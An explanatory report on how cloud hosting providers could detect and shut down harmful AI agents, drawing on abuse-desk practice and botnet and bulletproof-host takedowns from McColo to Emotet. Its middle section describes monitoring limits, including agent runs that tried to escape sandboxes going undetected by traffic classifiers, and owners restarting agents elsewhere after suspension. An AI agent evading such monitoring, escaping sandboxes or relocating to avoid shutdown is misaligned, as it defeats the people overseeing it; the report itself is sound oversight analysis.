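# Cloud Hosting Providers as Enforcers of AI Agent Safety

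## What a hosting provider can see and stop when a customer runs an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions with little human direction. It may sort its owner's email, watch prices, or write and run code. An agent that works around the clock needs a machine that stays on, and many owners rent one from a hosting provider, or host. Hosts rent out computers or computing services on which customers run their own software, and they already police what customers do with them. When spam or malware comes from a rented server, the complaint goes to the host's abuse desk, the staff and systems that handle such complaints, and the host can cut the server off.

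Hosting providers may be able to do for agent safety what abuse desks did for spam. An agent may do harm because its owner wants it to, because a stranger has taken it over, or because the model makes a bad choice that nobody asked for. In each case, the host can shut the agent down because it operates the hardware the agent runs on. How useful that power is depends on what the host can find out and how soon.

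### One task, traced through a rented server

Agents commonly run on a virtual private server (VPS), a rented share of a physical server that the customer controls like a separate machine. In *Your OpenClaw Agent Doesn't Sleep. Your Laptop Does*, Hall, Michels and Sekar explain how to put OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent program, on the smallest VPS sold by Akamai's hosting service Linode. The server needs no graphics processor because the AI model runs elsewhere. It runs the OpenClaw program, which by default checks every 30 minutes whether there is anything to do and responds to messages in between. The trade publication webhosting.today puts the monthly rent for such a server at roughly four euros at the German host Hetzner, and typical model fees at $20 to $60. The host gets the smaller part of what the owner spends, and at that price it can hardly pay a person to study any one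 customer.

Suppose the owner asks the agent, through the chat service Telegram, to check in for a flight. The OpenClaw process on the VPS receives the message and combines it with the earlier conversation, notes from the agent's memory and a description of the tools it may use. It sends this text to a model API, a paid network service that passes text to an AI model and returns the model's answer. The answer may be an instruction to open the airline's website. The process on the VPS opens the site and sends the resulting page back to the model, which chooses the next step. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the steps as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence (saving the session). The middle steps can repeat many times before the owner gets a reply.

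The model therefore chooses the actions in the model company's data centre, and the VPS carries them out. The airline's logs would show a visitor whose IP address (the numeric address of a machine on the internet) belongs to the host. The host carries all of this traffic, but encryption hides the contents. The host can still see that the server exchanged data with Telegram, a model company and an airline, as well as when and how much.

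### The companies between an agent and the internet

Several other companies stand along the path or near it, and each has a different part of the picture.

| Company | What it sees | What it normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| VPS host | Account and payment details; traffic volume, timing and destinations | Encrypted contents, prompts, the agent's purpose; files, unless it inspects the disk |
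| Managed application platform, which installs and maintains the agent software for the customer | The same, plus software settings and often a log of the agent's actions | The owner's reasons; model calls that it does not log |
| Sandbox service, which rents out isolated environments meant to limit what the software inside can reach | Running time, resource use, destinations, sometimes the code | The larger task to which the code belongs |
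| Content delivery network, which relays visitors' requests to its customers' websites | Requests to those websites, often in readable form | The agent's prompts and its visits to other sites |
| Domain registrar, which sells web addresses | The buyer's account and the domain's settings | Traffic |
| Access network, which connects a home or office | The subscriber; traffic volume and destinations | Encrypted contents |
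| Model API company | The account, the prompts, the model's answers | Events on the server, unless the agent sends them back as text |

What a VPS host can see and stop depends on which parts of the server it controls. *Anti-Abuse Best Common Practices for Hosting and Cloud Service Providers* (2015), from the anti-abuse industry group M3AAWG, assigns the hardware and operating system of a VPS to the provider and the software to the customer, who usually has administrator rights. Hetzner's *Guideline for locked products* (2020) shows samples of the evidence the company has when it locks a server. One log, of a scan for open machines, lists the time, source address, and destination address and port of each attempt. Another records 135,580 outgoing packets per second, above a threshold of 100,000. Hetzner tells customers that it has no further information and no software access to their servers.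 Another host, Contabo, says in *Are There Any Restrictions on The Content Allowed on My Server?* that it does not check what customers use their servers for unless there are violations of German law or its terms.

A VPS host keeps the customer's disk on its own hardware and could in principle read anything the customer has left unencrypted. An agent's files would be revealing. According to *OpenClaw*, a third-party guide to the program, the conversations, memory and skills are stored on the machine as plain text files. Hosts refrain from reading them mainly because of contracts, privacy law and the wish to keep their customers.

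*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers serve as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers of AI rules. It describes a similar limit on what providers can see, but for very large customers. Providers have billing information and basic data on how customers use the hardware, which is probably enough to recognise the training of an advanced model. To learn more about a workload, they need access to the customer's code and data. An ordinary agent is harder to spot this way because it uses so little computing power on the rented machine. The account data may also be false. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists of abusive addresses, reports in *How hosting providers can battle fraudulent sign-ups* (2012) that spammers buy cheap VPS plans with stolen credit cards because they expect to lose the account soon.

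A managed platform can do more. Bluehost, a large web host, sells one called GatorClaw. webhosting.today reports that GatorClaw keeps passwords and keys in an encrypted vault the agent can't reach, logs actions and asks for approval before risky ones. It does not intercept outgoing traffic. A single company can also fit more than one category. Vultr's *How to Deploy OpenClaw Autonomous AI Agent Platform* tells customers how to connect an agent on a Vultr server to Vultr's own model service, so Vultr can hold both the traffic records and the channel that carries the prompts. Cloudflare, best known as a content delivery network, has also published a way to run OpenClaw in short-lived sandboxes. As a content delivery network, it mostly passes complaints along. Cloudflare's *Customer abuse report obligations* directs reports to the domain owner, or to the owner's host if there is no abuse contact.

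### What a host can do, from a warning to a closed account

A host's measures were made for spam and floods of traffic, and some of them suit agents poorly.

1. Notify. The host forwards the complaint and asks for a remedy. The agent keeps running in the meantime.
2. Rate-limit. Hetzner caps how many cloud resources each account can create, which slows a customer who wants a hundred agents at once. A host can also cut a server's connection speed. That works against a flood of packets, but an agent that exchanges text with a model needs very little bandwidth.
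3. Block a port. Ports are numbered channels for different kinds of traffic. Time4VPS's *Abuse issue handing* mentions closing port 25, which mail servers use to pass messages to each other. An agent that sends mail through a webmail site uses port 443, the channel for nearly all encrypted web traffic, its own model calls included.
4. Isolate. Leaseweb, a Dutch host, may "null-route" an address, so that the network discards everything sent to it, or disable the server's physical network port. Hetzner's version sometimes leaves a single opening through which the customer can connect from home and make repairs.
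5. Suspend. The host stops the service and keeps the data.
6. Terminate. The host ends the account. M3AAWG advises giving the customer some time to retrieve data, except where the account is fraudulent.

Isolation is the first of these measures that reliably stops an ordinary agent, and the host does not need to understand the agent to use it. The process may still be running on the server, but it can no longer reach the model, so it cannot choose a next action. Everything else the customer runs on that server also goes offline, and a task may stop halfway. Isolation does not cancel the agent's passwords and keys for other services, and an owner who has a copy of the agent's files can restart it at another host with its memory intact.

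### One abuse report, from arrival to decision

Suppose an agent on a VPS starts guessing passwords at an online shop. The shop's operator finds the IP address in the server logs, looks up its holder in a public register and sends a report to the host's abuse contact. The report contains the IP address, a time and some log lines. It probably does not mention an AI agent, because an agent, a simple script and a patient human can look the same to the shop.

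At many hosts, a program processes abuse reports first. *How does your Abuse system work?*, from the Dutch host Snel, describes software that parses the report, finds the customer behind the address and opens a ticket. M3AAWG's scheme then ranks the complaint. Child exploitation is critical, followed by distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines, and the command servers of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled by one operator. Password guessing is medium, spam is low and port scanning is very low. The scheme has no category for an agent that has gone wrong, so the host files such a case under whatever the agent did.

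The customer now gets a notice with a deadline. Leaseweb warns in its standard text that if the customer fails to act, it may block the address or suspend or terminate the account without further warning. Hetzner's *Digital Services Act* sets out a procedure for illegal content, under which the customer must remove the material or explain why the report is mistaken. If the customer doesn't respond by the deadline, Hetzner sends an automatic reminder. After that, it reserves the right to lock the address once a member of its abuse team has checked the content by hand. The lock stays until the customer removes the content or explains it. At Leaseweb, a customer who disputes a notice typically waits up to 48 hours for a compliance officer to review the submission.

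Snel and Contabo allow 24 hours. So does Advin Servers, a smaller host, which says the companies that lease it IP addresses hold it to a time limit. An agent on OpenClaw's default schedule wakes 48 times in that period. The agent may also manage the inbox that receives the notice. Some hosts avoid the delay. Time4VPS, for example, suspends the server when it opens a ticket for spam, attacks, malware or phishing, and hears the customer's explanation afterwards. This stops harm sooner but leads to more wrongful suspensions.

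A host's practice can differ widely from its written procedure. In *Tickets to Hide*, Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026) studied the internal records of a host that Dutch investigators had raided in 2020. Over nine years, the host received 1.3 million abuse reports, and only 2.6% led to a notice to the customer. Excluding copyright complaints, which made up about 77% of the reports, the figure was 9.7%. The rate was 45.6% for child sexual abuse material and other harmful content, 19% for spam, and 8.6% for malware, phishing and password guessing. The median time to send a notice was 48 hours. The researchers found only four customers whom the host had terminated over abuse, all because of DDoS attacks.

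This host had a bad reputation, so its rates are weak evidence about the average company, but the pattern of its reactions is more informative. Of Spamhaus's reports on botnet command servers, 84% led to a notice, while automatic reports from Fail2Ban, a program that many server owners use against password guessing, rarely led to action. Spamhaus can extend a listing from one address to the host's entire network, which stops thousands of paying customers from sending email. The host also looked for outgoing DDoS attacks on its own initiative because they strained its network. Bijmans and colleagues conclude that it made the minimum effort and acted where its business was at risk. By that logic, many harms from agents would get little attention. For example, if an agent defrauds people through a webmail account, the messages come from the webmail company's addresses, so the host's reputation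 with blocklist operators does not suffer.

### Agents at home, and agents that look alike

An owner can also run an agent without a hosting provider. Hall and colleagues wrote their guide because most people were running OpenClaw on laptops at the time, and freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists an old desktop as an option for an always-on machine. The access network still carries the traffic, and the model API company still receives the prompts. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* explains how to avoid the model API company too, by running a freely downloadable model on the owner's graphics card. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting AI models in use, and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial production. The ratings apply to major commercial providers, and Ansari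 identifies models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage.

Running an agent at home has drawbacks. Laptops sleep, connections drop, and the internet provider usually knows the subscriber's name. Someone who wants two hundred agents will find it easier to rent servers. But a strict host cannot prevent a determined owner from moving an agent home, and it will never receive complaints about agents that ran at home from the start.

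The other limit, which applies even to agents on rented servers, is that identifying harmful agents is much harder than detecting agents at all. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that packet sizes and timing in encrypted traffic leave recognisable signatures when people use agents, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which such signals identified the underlying model with 97.7% balanced accuracy. A host could probably use these signals to learn which of its customers run agents, but not as easily to learn which agents are harmful.

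Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the network traffic of 3,114 agent runs, 416 of them cybersecurity misuse, and tried 13 existing methods of traffic analysis on a test set of 189 benign and 20 malicious runs. Every method scored at least 90% accuracy, but calling every run benign would score 90.4%. Seven of the 13 missed more than half of the malicious runs. Four of them caught nearly all the attacks on websites, which involve scanning and other conspicuous traffic, but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox, where the traffic looked like that of ordinary programming.

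Some methods did better, including Deep Fingerprinting, which caught 17 of the 20 harmful tasks and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless ones. Even these error rates would be a problem for a host. Among 100,000 agents of which 100 were harmful, the same rates would produce 85 correct alarms and roughly 1,100 false ones, or more than 12 innocent customers flagged for each guilty one. The methods might do better in practice, because Li and colleagues hid the destination addresses, which a host can see. They might also do worse, because they were trained on other runs of the same 20 tasks, and a new kind of misuse would differ more from the training data.

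Better classifiers would still not settle whether an attack is authorized. Companies pay security testers to attack their own websites, and an agent doing that job sends much the same traffic as a criminal's agent. Some of the "malicious" runs in the dataset were permitted attacks on Juice Shop, a practice website built with security holes for people to find.

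## McColo, 2008: spam and the disconnection of a host

Bijmans and colleagues studied the records of a Dutch host that acted on abuse mainly when its own business was at risk. People fighting spam from outside the hosting companies found a way to create that risk.

### Blocklists and the cost of a spamming customer

A spammer pays very little to send a million emails. The recipients' networks pay to store and filter them, while the host that rents the spammer a server still collects its fee. Without outside pressure, a host that evicts a spammer loses a paying customer and gains nothing.

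Shared blocklists changed that. When a machine tries to deliver a message, the receiving mail server can look up the machine's IP address in a list of known offenders and refuse the message if the address is listed. An operator like Spamhaus only publishes the list, and the owner of each mail server decides whether to use it. But once enough owners use the same list, a machine at a listed address can deliver mail to hardly anyone. When the operator extends a listing to the host's whole network, a shop or a law firm that has never sent spam finds its mail refused too. It complains to the host and may leave, and losing such customers costs the host more than running an abuse desk.

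By 2008 mail providers were using these lists routinely. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied the incoming mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. For some customers, the provider refused mail from addresses on a Spamhaus list before its content filter checked the message.

Botnets weakened the incentive, however. A botnet sends spam from hijacked computers, so their addresses end up on the lists, while the command server doesn't need to send any. A host could therefore rent servers to some of the world's largest spam operations without its own addresses showing up as sources of spam.

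### The case against McColo

McColo was a hosting company with servers in an office tower in San Jose, California. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* places the people who controlled it in Moscow. Its customers included operators of fake pharmacies and sites with child sexual abuse images, but it became notorious for botnets. *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?* (Krebs, 2008) named Srizbi, Rustock, Mega-D and Cutwail as botnets that may have had their main command servers there. eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* quotes researchers at the security firm Marshal, who placed Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock, three of the most prolific spam botnets, at McColo. Clayton, citing the security company SecureWorks, puts the number of major botnets there at six.

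None of these researchers needed McColo's cooperation. One group, Project Honey Pot, had placed dummy email addresses on more than 20,000 websites, a different address for each site. People rarely noticed the addresses, but programs that collect addresses for spammers picked them up. The project recorded the IP address of every visitor, so when spam arrived at a dummy address, it could look up which machine had collected that address. This linked collecting programs at McColo to more than 30 million spam messages since June 2006. This kind of evidence shows what a host's customers are doing without anyone reading their disks or intercepting their traffic.

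Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the Washington Post, spent four months gathering such findings from security companies. According to his first report, which a member posted to the mailing list of the network operators' group NANOG (2008), he contacted the companies that managed more than 90% of McColo's connection to the internet on Monday, 10 November 2008. The two main ones were Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing. These "upstream" networks sold McColo access to the rest of the internet and had much the same power over it that a host has over its customers. They cut it off the next day at about 1:30 p.m. California time, although nobody had charged McColo with a crime.

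The upstream networks took a day to act on the evidence, but Spamhaus writes that it and others had been warning about McColo for several years. Benny Ng, Hurricane Electric's director of infrastructure, told Krebs that there had been "no compelling overall picture" until the newspaper's report. Ng said that the company watched the blocklists for addresses that sent spam, but that these would not have revealed the command servers, and that it did not inspect its customers' traffic because privacy law forbade it. John Bambenek of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, did not believe that the upstream networks had been unaware.

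Ng's explanation is plausible for the automatic checks, but it does not explain why years of public warnings led to nothing. McColo was paying the upstream networks, and its spam was not disrupting their own mail. The difference in November was that a national newspaper was asking them about McColo.

The police had not stopped McColo either. A federal official told Krebs privately that investigators had been looking into the company but were struggling to build a case that would convince a jury it was complicit. Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing could stop serving McColo without proving what its managers knew.

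McColo was back online within days, on Saturday, 15 November, after finding a reseller who connected it to the European network Telia at a site in San Jose. Its servers had not moved and kept their old IP addresses. The malware on the infected computers was still trying to reach those addresses, so the bots began sending spam again as soon as McColo was online, according to Spamhaus. Telia cancelled the connection after complaints from security researchers, and Spamhaus says it lasted only a few hours. The security company FireEye estimated that this may have been long enough for Rustock's operators to regain between 10,000 and 15,000 of their roughly 100,000 machines.

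### How far spam fell, and for how long

Spam fell at once. The email security firm IronPort put the drop at about 66% by Tuesday evening, according to *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (Krebs, 2008), while *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (Computerworld, 2008) reports a figure of more than 40% from the same firm's researchers. Spamhaus saw attempted deliveries fall by about 60%. *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* (Claburn, 2008) reports an average of 11.9 spam messages per second over the following day, down from 30.1 the month before, also a 60% drop.

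Other estimates of the drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus attributes this range to some companies counting spam only after their blocklists had refused most of it. Those blocklists had already been stopping the bots' messages, so these companies measured little change when the bots stopped sending. Clayton's data from the British provider fit this explanation. Mail refused because its sender was on a blocklist fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. Mail to nonexistent addresses, which had reached 900,000 messages on some days, dropped to about 50,000. The disconnection greatly reduced the load on mail servers, but people whose providers already filtered well would have noticed little difference in their inboxes.

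People disagreed from the start about how long the relief would last. One contributor to the NANOG list called the disconnection "whack-a-mole" because the computers were still infected and the people controlling them were still free. The contributor expected the machines to start sending spam again within a week.

That was too pessimistic. Spam was still low at the British provider on 24 November, when Clayton's data end. By 7 February 2009, Hines was writing in *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* (2009) that attacking spam at its source can work, but apparently not for long. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009), a conference paper based on a security company's data on spam-sending addresses, found reductions in 87% of the regions that sent spam, but also that the total volume had returned to its earlier level.

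So the drop in spam lasted at least two weeks and was fading within three months. If spam fell by 60% and then climbed back steadily over three months, the disconnection prevented roughly 27 days' worth of spam at the old rate. One reporter's investigation and two companies' decisions had a large effect, but they fell far short of solving the problem.

### Pricewert, 2009: a court order instead of a phone call

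In June 2009, seven months after McColo was disconnected, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, sued a similar host called Pricewert, which traded as 3FN among other names. *US shuts 'criminal' internet service provider* (Menn, 2009) reported that this was the first time the agency had sued an internet provider and immediately shut it down.

The FTC alleged that Pricewert ignored complaints, recruited criminals as customers, advertised in a forum where they met, and helped to run botnets. It said command servers at 3FN controlled more than 4,500 malicious programs. The agency had chat logs in which senior employees discussed with customers how to set up their botnets. It also alleged that Pricewert sometimes responded to complaints by moving the customer to another of its IP addresses, so anyone who had reported or blocked the old address had to start again.

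Some of this evidence came from McColo. NASA investigators had traced intrusions into the agency's computers to McColo's servers, and according to the Associated Press' *FTC shuts allegedly rogue Internet provider* (2009), a search warrant later revealed that those servers had also carried chats between 3FN's staff and its customers. In at least this instance, investigators still got useful records, although Spamhaus had assumed that disconnecting McColo would set back police investigations.

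The court's temporary order required Pricewert's upstream networks and data centres to stop serving it, and froze its assets. Pricewert was disconnected in the same way as McColo, but this time the companies that did it had no choice. A reseller that took Pricewert on by mistake, as one had done with McColo, would have been dealing with a company under a court order. The following year, the FTC (2010) announced a permanent ban, the sale of the servers by a court-appointed receiver, and an order to hand over $1.08 million.

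A court order is therefore harder to undo than an upstream network's decision, and it can take the host's money as well as its connection. It is also much harder to obtain. The FTC needed enough proof of collusion to convince a judge, help from NASA, Spamhaus, the security company Symantec and others, and a defendant whose servers and suppliers were within reach of an American court.

### Hosts that plan for their own shutdown

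McColo and Pricewert were both bulletproof hosts, the trade's term for companies that knowingly serve criminals and ignore abuse reports. Customers pay extra for a host that won't act on complaints, so the pressure that led ordinary hosts to set up abuse desks has little effect on these companies, and governments have turned to sanctions, which freeze a company's assets and forbid others to do business with it.

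In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host. The US Treasury accused it of supporting attacks by LockBit, a ransomware group that locks victims' files and demands payment (announcement reposted by TripleHelix, 2025, in *United States, Australia, and the United Kingdom Jointly Sanction Key Infrastructure*). Britain also sanctioned six Zservers employees and XHost Internet Solutions, a British company it described as a front for Zservers. The law firm Willkie (2025) notes that the American measures automatically extend to any entity in which sanctioned persons own half or more. Sanctioned owners therefore can't legally avoid the measures by using a new company name, but a data centre that gets an order from an unfamiliar company has to find out who owns it.

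The United States sanctioned Aeza, another Russian host, the same year. Aeza's leadership then began a rebranding, according to The Dallas Express, and registered a British company, Hypercore, to take over its infrastructure. In November 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as well, and the US Treasury also sanctioned Aeza's new director. The governments identified the replacement within months, but Aeza had created it at least as quickly.

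The same round of sanctions covered Media Land, a host in St Petersburg. The Australian Federal Police (2025) say its operators had served criminals for ten years. Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups* lists LockBit among the groups that used it. LockBit therefore appears to have used both Zservers and Media Land, and a gang with several hosts can lose one and keep operating.

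American prosecutors secretly indicted Media Land, a sister company and three of their managers in December 2024, and the Department of Justice made the indictment public in July 2026. It lists 42 victims in 21 states, according to McClallen (2026), *Russian Nationals Charged in Sprawling Cybercrime Scheme Targeting U.S. Infrastructure*. Officials put the losses at more than $62 million. They had been investigating since 2019, according to CyberScoop's *Russian trio indicted for allegedly running bulletproof hosting providers that spurred cybercrime*, so the charges took seven years to become public, whereas McColo's upstream networks took a day to disconnect it.

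Media Land did have suppliers within reach of Western courts. It ran infrastructure in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States as well as in China. Bulletproof hosts often depend on ordinary data centres and networks, which can cut off a host if they learn who it is.

The most recent case shows how far the business has adapted. In October 2026 the FBI and prosecutors seized the web domain of Virtualine, which also went by the names Secury, Massgod, Spamhouse, Lanedo and Omegatech. The Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) quotes one of its advertisements: "Virtualine ignored more abuse than your last three therapists." Pricewert had allegedly moved its customers between its own addresses, but Virtualine went further with an "additional protection plan" that it began to advertise in March 2026. If the police sent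 an official request about a customer, Virtualine would move that customer's server to a shell company with no visible connection to Virtualine and switch the server back on.

The seizure was limited. TRM Labs, a research firm that tracks cryptocurrency payments, cautioned that losing a domain makes a service harder to find but does not prove that its operator has stopped or that customers have lost their servers (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*). When prosecutors announced the seizure, Virtualine was still hosting a website where customers of a criminal forum exchanged illegal images. By TRM's count, Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the criminal money sent to the bulletproof hosts it tracked in 2026, more than any other. McColo's disconnection temporarily removed more than half of the world's spam. These measures differ, but they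 suggest that closing a single host today would interrupt a smaller share of the harm than it did in 2008.

### Does closing a host only move the harm?

There is good evidence that criminals change hosts when theirs is shut down. Many of McColo's command servers had come from Atrivo, another American host, which went offline shortly before McColo. Within days of McColo's disconnection, Spamhaus saw some of the same operations moving to Russia. Aeza's new company and Virtualine's protection plan are later examples.

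Spam stayed down for weeks after McColo was disconnected, and the criminals lost money, which does not fit the stronger claim that a shutdown achieves nothing except a change of address. Krebs cites a University of California estimate that the Storm botnet, which had once sent about a fifth of all spam, earned its owners between $7,000 and $9,000 a day. At that rate, a month offline would cost them between $210,000 and $270,000. The shutdown may also have had a lasting effect, even though spam returned to its old volume. The 2009 conference paper found that the number of spam sources was still growing, so there might have been more spam by then without the disconnection. It's hard to say how much more, because nobody could observe what would have happened otherwise.

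The people behind the recent cases do not promise more than this. An FBI official said the Media Land charges were meant to make criminals "work harder, take greater risks" and lose their anonymity. On that view, repeated shutdowns are worthwhile if each does more harm to the criminals than to everyone else.

Moving can also cause new harm. Spamhaus warned that the gangs would have to infect many more computers with malware that did not depend on McColo's addresses, so it expected a wave of hacked websites. Researchers at the SANS Internet Storm Center also objected, in DShield's *Thoughts on Security Intelligence (McColo Corp alleged spam/malware host knocked offline)*, that a criminal host left online can be a source of intelligence.

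A host that shuts down a criminal's AI agent should expect to disrupt its owner for much less time than Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing disrupted spammers by disconnecting McColo. McColo's customers had hundreds of thousands of infected machines set to get instructions from addresses that no longer worked, and regaining control of them took time. An agent's owner needs little more than a copy of its files to restart it at another host, and a criminal who had prepared for a shutdown could probably do so the same day.

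But displacement requires someone who wants the harm to continue. If someone has hijacked an agent, or the model has made a bad choice, the owner usually wants the harm to stop. An owner who learns of the problem from a suspension notice has good reason to repair the agent before restarting it anywhere. McColo's customers wanted to keep sending spam, so its quick return is poor evidence about how well suspension would work against accidents and hijackings.

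## Botnet takedowns from Conficker to Operation Endgame

Disconnecting McColo stopped so much spam because several large botnets kept their command servers at that one company. When a botnet's operator spreads the servers across many hosts and countries, no single provider can disconnect them all. Investigators then have to work out how the infected computers find their instructions and block every route at about the same time.

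### How a botnet gets its instructions

An infected computer usually initiates contact with a botnet's servers. FBI agent Blair Newman (2021) described this process for the botnet Emotet in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*. Roughly every fifteen minutes, the malware tried dozens of IP addresses in turn. Most belonged to hacked web servers whose owners were apparently unaware of the hack. These servers forwarded the traffic through another layer of machines to the servers that held the criminals' control panels. The criminals rented all the machines behind the hacked web servers, so some hosting providers had victims as customers, while others had the criminals.

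If the malware contains fixed IP addresses, defenders can seize the servers or ask upstream networks to discard the traffic. Many operators use domain names instead, because they can point a name to a new server when a host closes the old one. Defenders then need help from the registrar that sold the name, or from the registry, the organisation that keeps the master list for an ending such as .com. Once defenders control the name, they can point it to a harmless server of their own, which is called sinkholing. The infected computers keep connecting but get no instructions, and the sinkhole logs the addresses they connect from.

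Some malware calculates a new list of domain names every day. The operator runs the same calculation, registers a few of the names and waits for the infected computers to connect. Defenders who have reverse-engineered the malware can run the calculation too, and register or block the names first.

The infected machines in a peer-to-peer botnet pass instructions to each other, so the botnet doesn't need a central server and is harder to stop. Still, on 31 August 2026, authorities in four countries sinkholed Sality, one such botnet that had given its operator access to up to a million machines at its peak, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026).

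### Conficker, 2009: blocking 50,000 names a day

Conficker, a worm (malware that copies itself from one computer to the next), appeared in October 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) gives an account from inside ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. The worm's first two versions each generated 250 domain names a day, the first across five domain endings and the second across eight. A company called Support Intelligence began registering 500 names a day at its own expense and pointing them to sinkholes. Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009) puts the cost at thousands of dollars per day.

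In February 2009, the registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to block the names, so nobody had to buy them. ICANN took on persuading the national registries to do the same. The participants later called themselves the Conficker Working Group.

The worm's creators responded within weeks. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), a new version would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 endings from 1 April, a hundred times as many as before. At the old prices, registering them all would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Blocking them was cheaper, but it needed the cooperation of 110 registries, each of which had to block an average of about 455 new names a day. If a single registry did nothing, the worm's creators could have used any of its names to reach some of the infected machines.

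Of the 110 domain endings, 103 were national ones, such as .in for India. According to SecurityWeek, their registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN and often had to follow local law. Some refused to block anything without a court order. The registries also had to check the lists against existing registrations, because a generated name could match the address of a real website. Afilias, which ran several endings, told InternetNews (*Conficker*) that it had already blocked more than 300,000 names and would probably pass a million that year.

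Hosting providers had little to do with the blocking, since a blocked domain name never led to a rented server. The effort had very little legal force and relied on volunteers, personal contacts, and ICANN's willingness to be flexible about its contracts with registries.

The US Department of Homeland Security funded a review of the effort, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the working group considered its biggest success to be keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the botnet, and its biggest failure to be not cleaning the infected computers. About seven million were still infected in October 2009. The researchers running the sinkholes could see these machines but could not use the worm to repair them, because it accepted only code signed with its author's secret key.

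The success was incomplete because Conficker's creators had evidently kept some contact with infected computers. In April 2009, they released an update that moved infected computers to peer-to-peer communication, which needs no domain names.

### Rustock, 2011: US marshals at the data centre

Rustock had survived the disconnection of McColo. At its height in 2010, it sent 47.5% of the world's spam, according to a Symantec figure in iTnews' *Microsoft details Rustock botnet takedown*. Microsoft needed the servers themselves to shut Rustock down, because its malware relied on fixed IP addresses and taking over domain names would not have been enough.

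Brian Krebs explained the legal theory in Krebs on Security (2011). In an earlier case against the botnet Waledac, a court had given Microsoft 276 domain names, but the same legal route did not extend to physical property, so Microsoft's lawyers turned to the Lanham Act. This American trademark statute can allow the seizure of infringing goods without notice, with a hearing several days later. Companies had long used it against fake handbags and pirated DVDs. Microsoft asked to seize the command servers' hard drives because it expected them to hold templates for spam that abused its trademarks and those of Pfizer, the maker of Viagra.

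The security company FireEye helped trace Rustock's command servers. FireEye's Alex Lanstein, quoted in IT Pro's *The impact of the Rustock takedown*, said the court filings began only when the team was fairly sure it had found all of the roughly 96 servers. On 16 March 2011, marshals and Microsoft staff went to five hosting providers in seven American cities. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) adds that upstream networks cut off the command addresses, Dutch police helped dismantle the part of the system outside the United States, and a Chinese emergency response team helped block domains that Rustock could have used to recover. The court also gave Microsoft control of more than 1,500 such fallback domains.

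All but two of Rustock's command servers were at American hosts, many of them small companies. The servers had lasted 251 days on average. Microsoft did not accuse the hosts of complicity. Wholesale Internet in Kansas City, which had 16 of the servers, said it had never heard of Rustock before the marshals came. Spamhaus and Shadowserver, which both send abuse reports to hosts, disputed this and said they had filed several reports with the company over the previous six months.

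Whichever account is right, hosts that nobody considered criminal had served one of the world's largest spam operations for months. Krebs also found that the operators had repeatedly returned to the same hosts.

The Composite Block List, an anti-spam group, saw Rustock's output fall to essentially zero that afternoon. Microsoft counted 1,601,619 infected IP addresses in March. The count fell to 702,860 by June, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft chops Rustock botnet in half*, and to 421,827 by September, 74% below the March figure (Microsoft, 2011). Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because people replace old computers. But the botnet was still shrinking after six months, whereas spam was already recovering three months after McColo's disconnection.

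Critics of the method included Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, who warned that a hard drive can hold much more than the evidence in a case. The problem is greater when the target is a VPS, because the underlying physical server may also hold unrelated customers' data.

### Emotet, 2021: a police file for infected computers

Emotet spread through email and installed other criminals' malware, including ransomware. In 2017, it disabled the network of a school district in North Carolina for about two weeks and caused more than $1.4 million in losses. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its infrastructure, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

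Newman told the court that one police force replaced a file on an Emotet server with a file of its own. Infected computers downloaded the new file as a routine update. It changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with machines that the police controlled. The computers then reported to the police servers, which logged their addresses so that someone could warn the owners.

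Police forces had used their national powers to access the servers on their territory. But the file would also change malware on computers in the United States, so the FBI obtained warrants. A federal rule lets a single judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. Newman said the FBI was asking for them "out of an abundance of caution", because foreign officers had placed the file.

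Hosts mostly received information. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that the FBI notified more than 20 American hosts of over 45 IP addresses on their networks that the criminals behind Emotet had compromised. The FBI also told authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of other compromised addresses.

Police had identified about 1.6 million computers infected with Emotet worldwide, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. By 19 February, after more than three weeks, only about 2,000 of the American computers, roughly 4%, had received the file. A computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to get it. The file did not remove any ransomware or password stealers that Emotet had installed.

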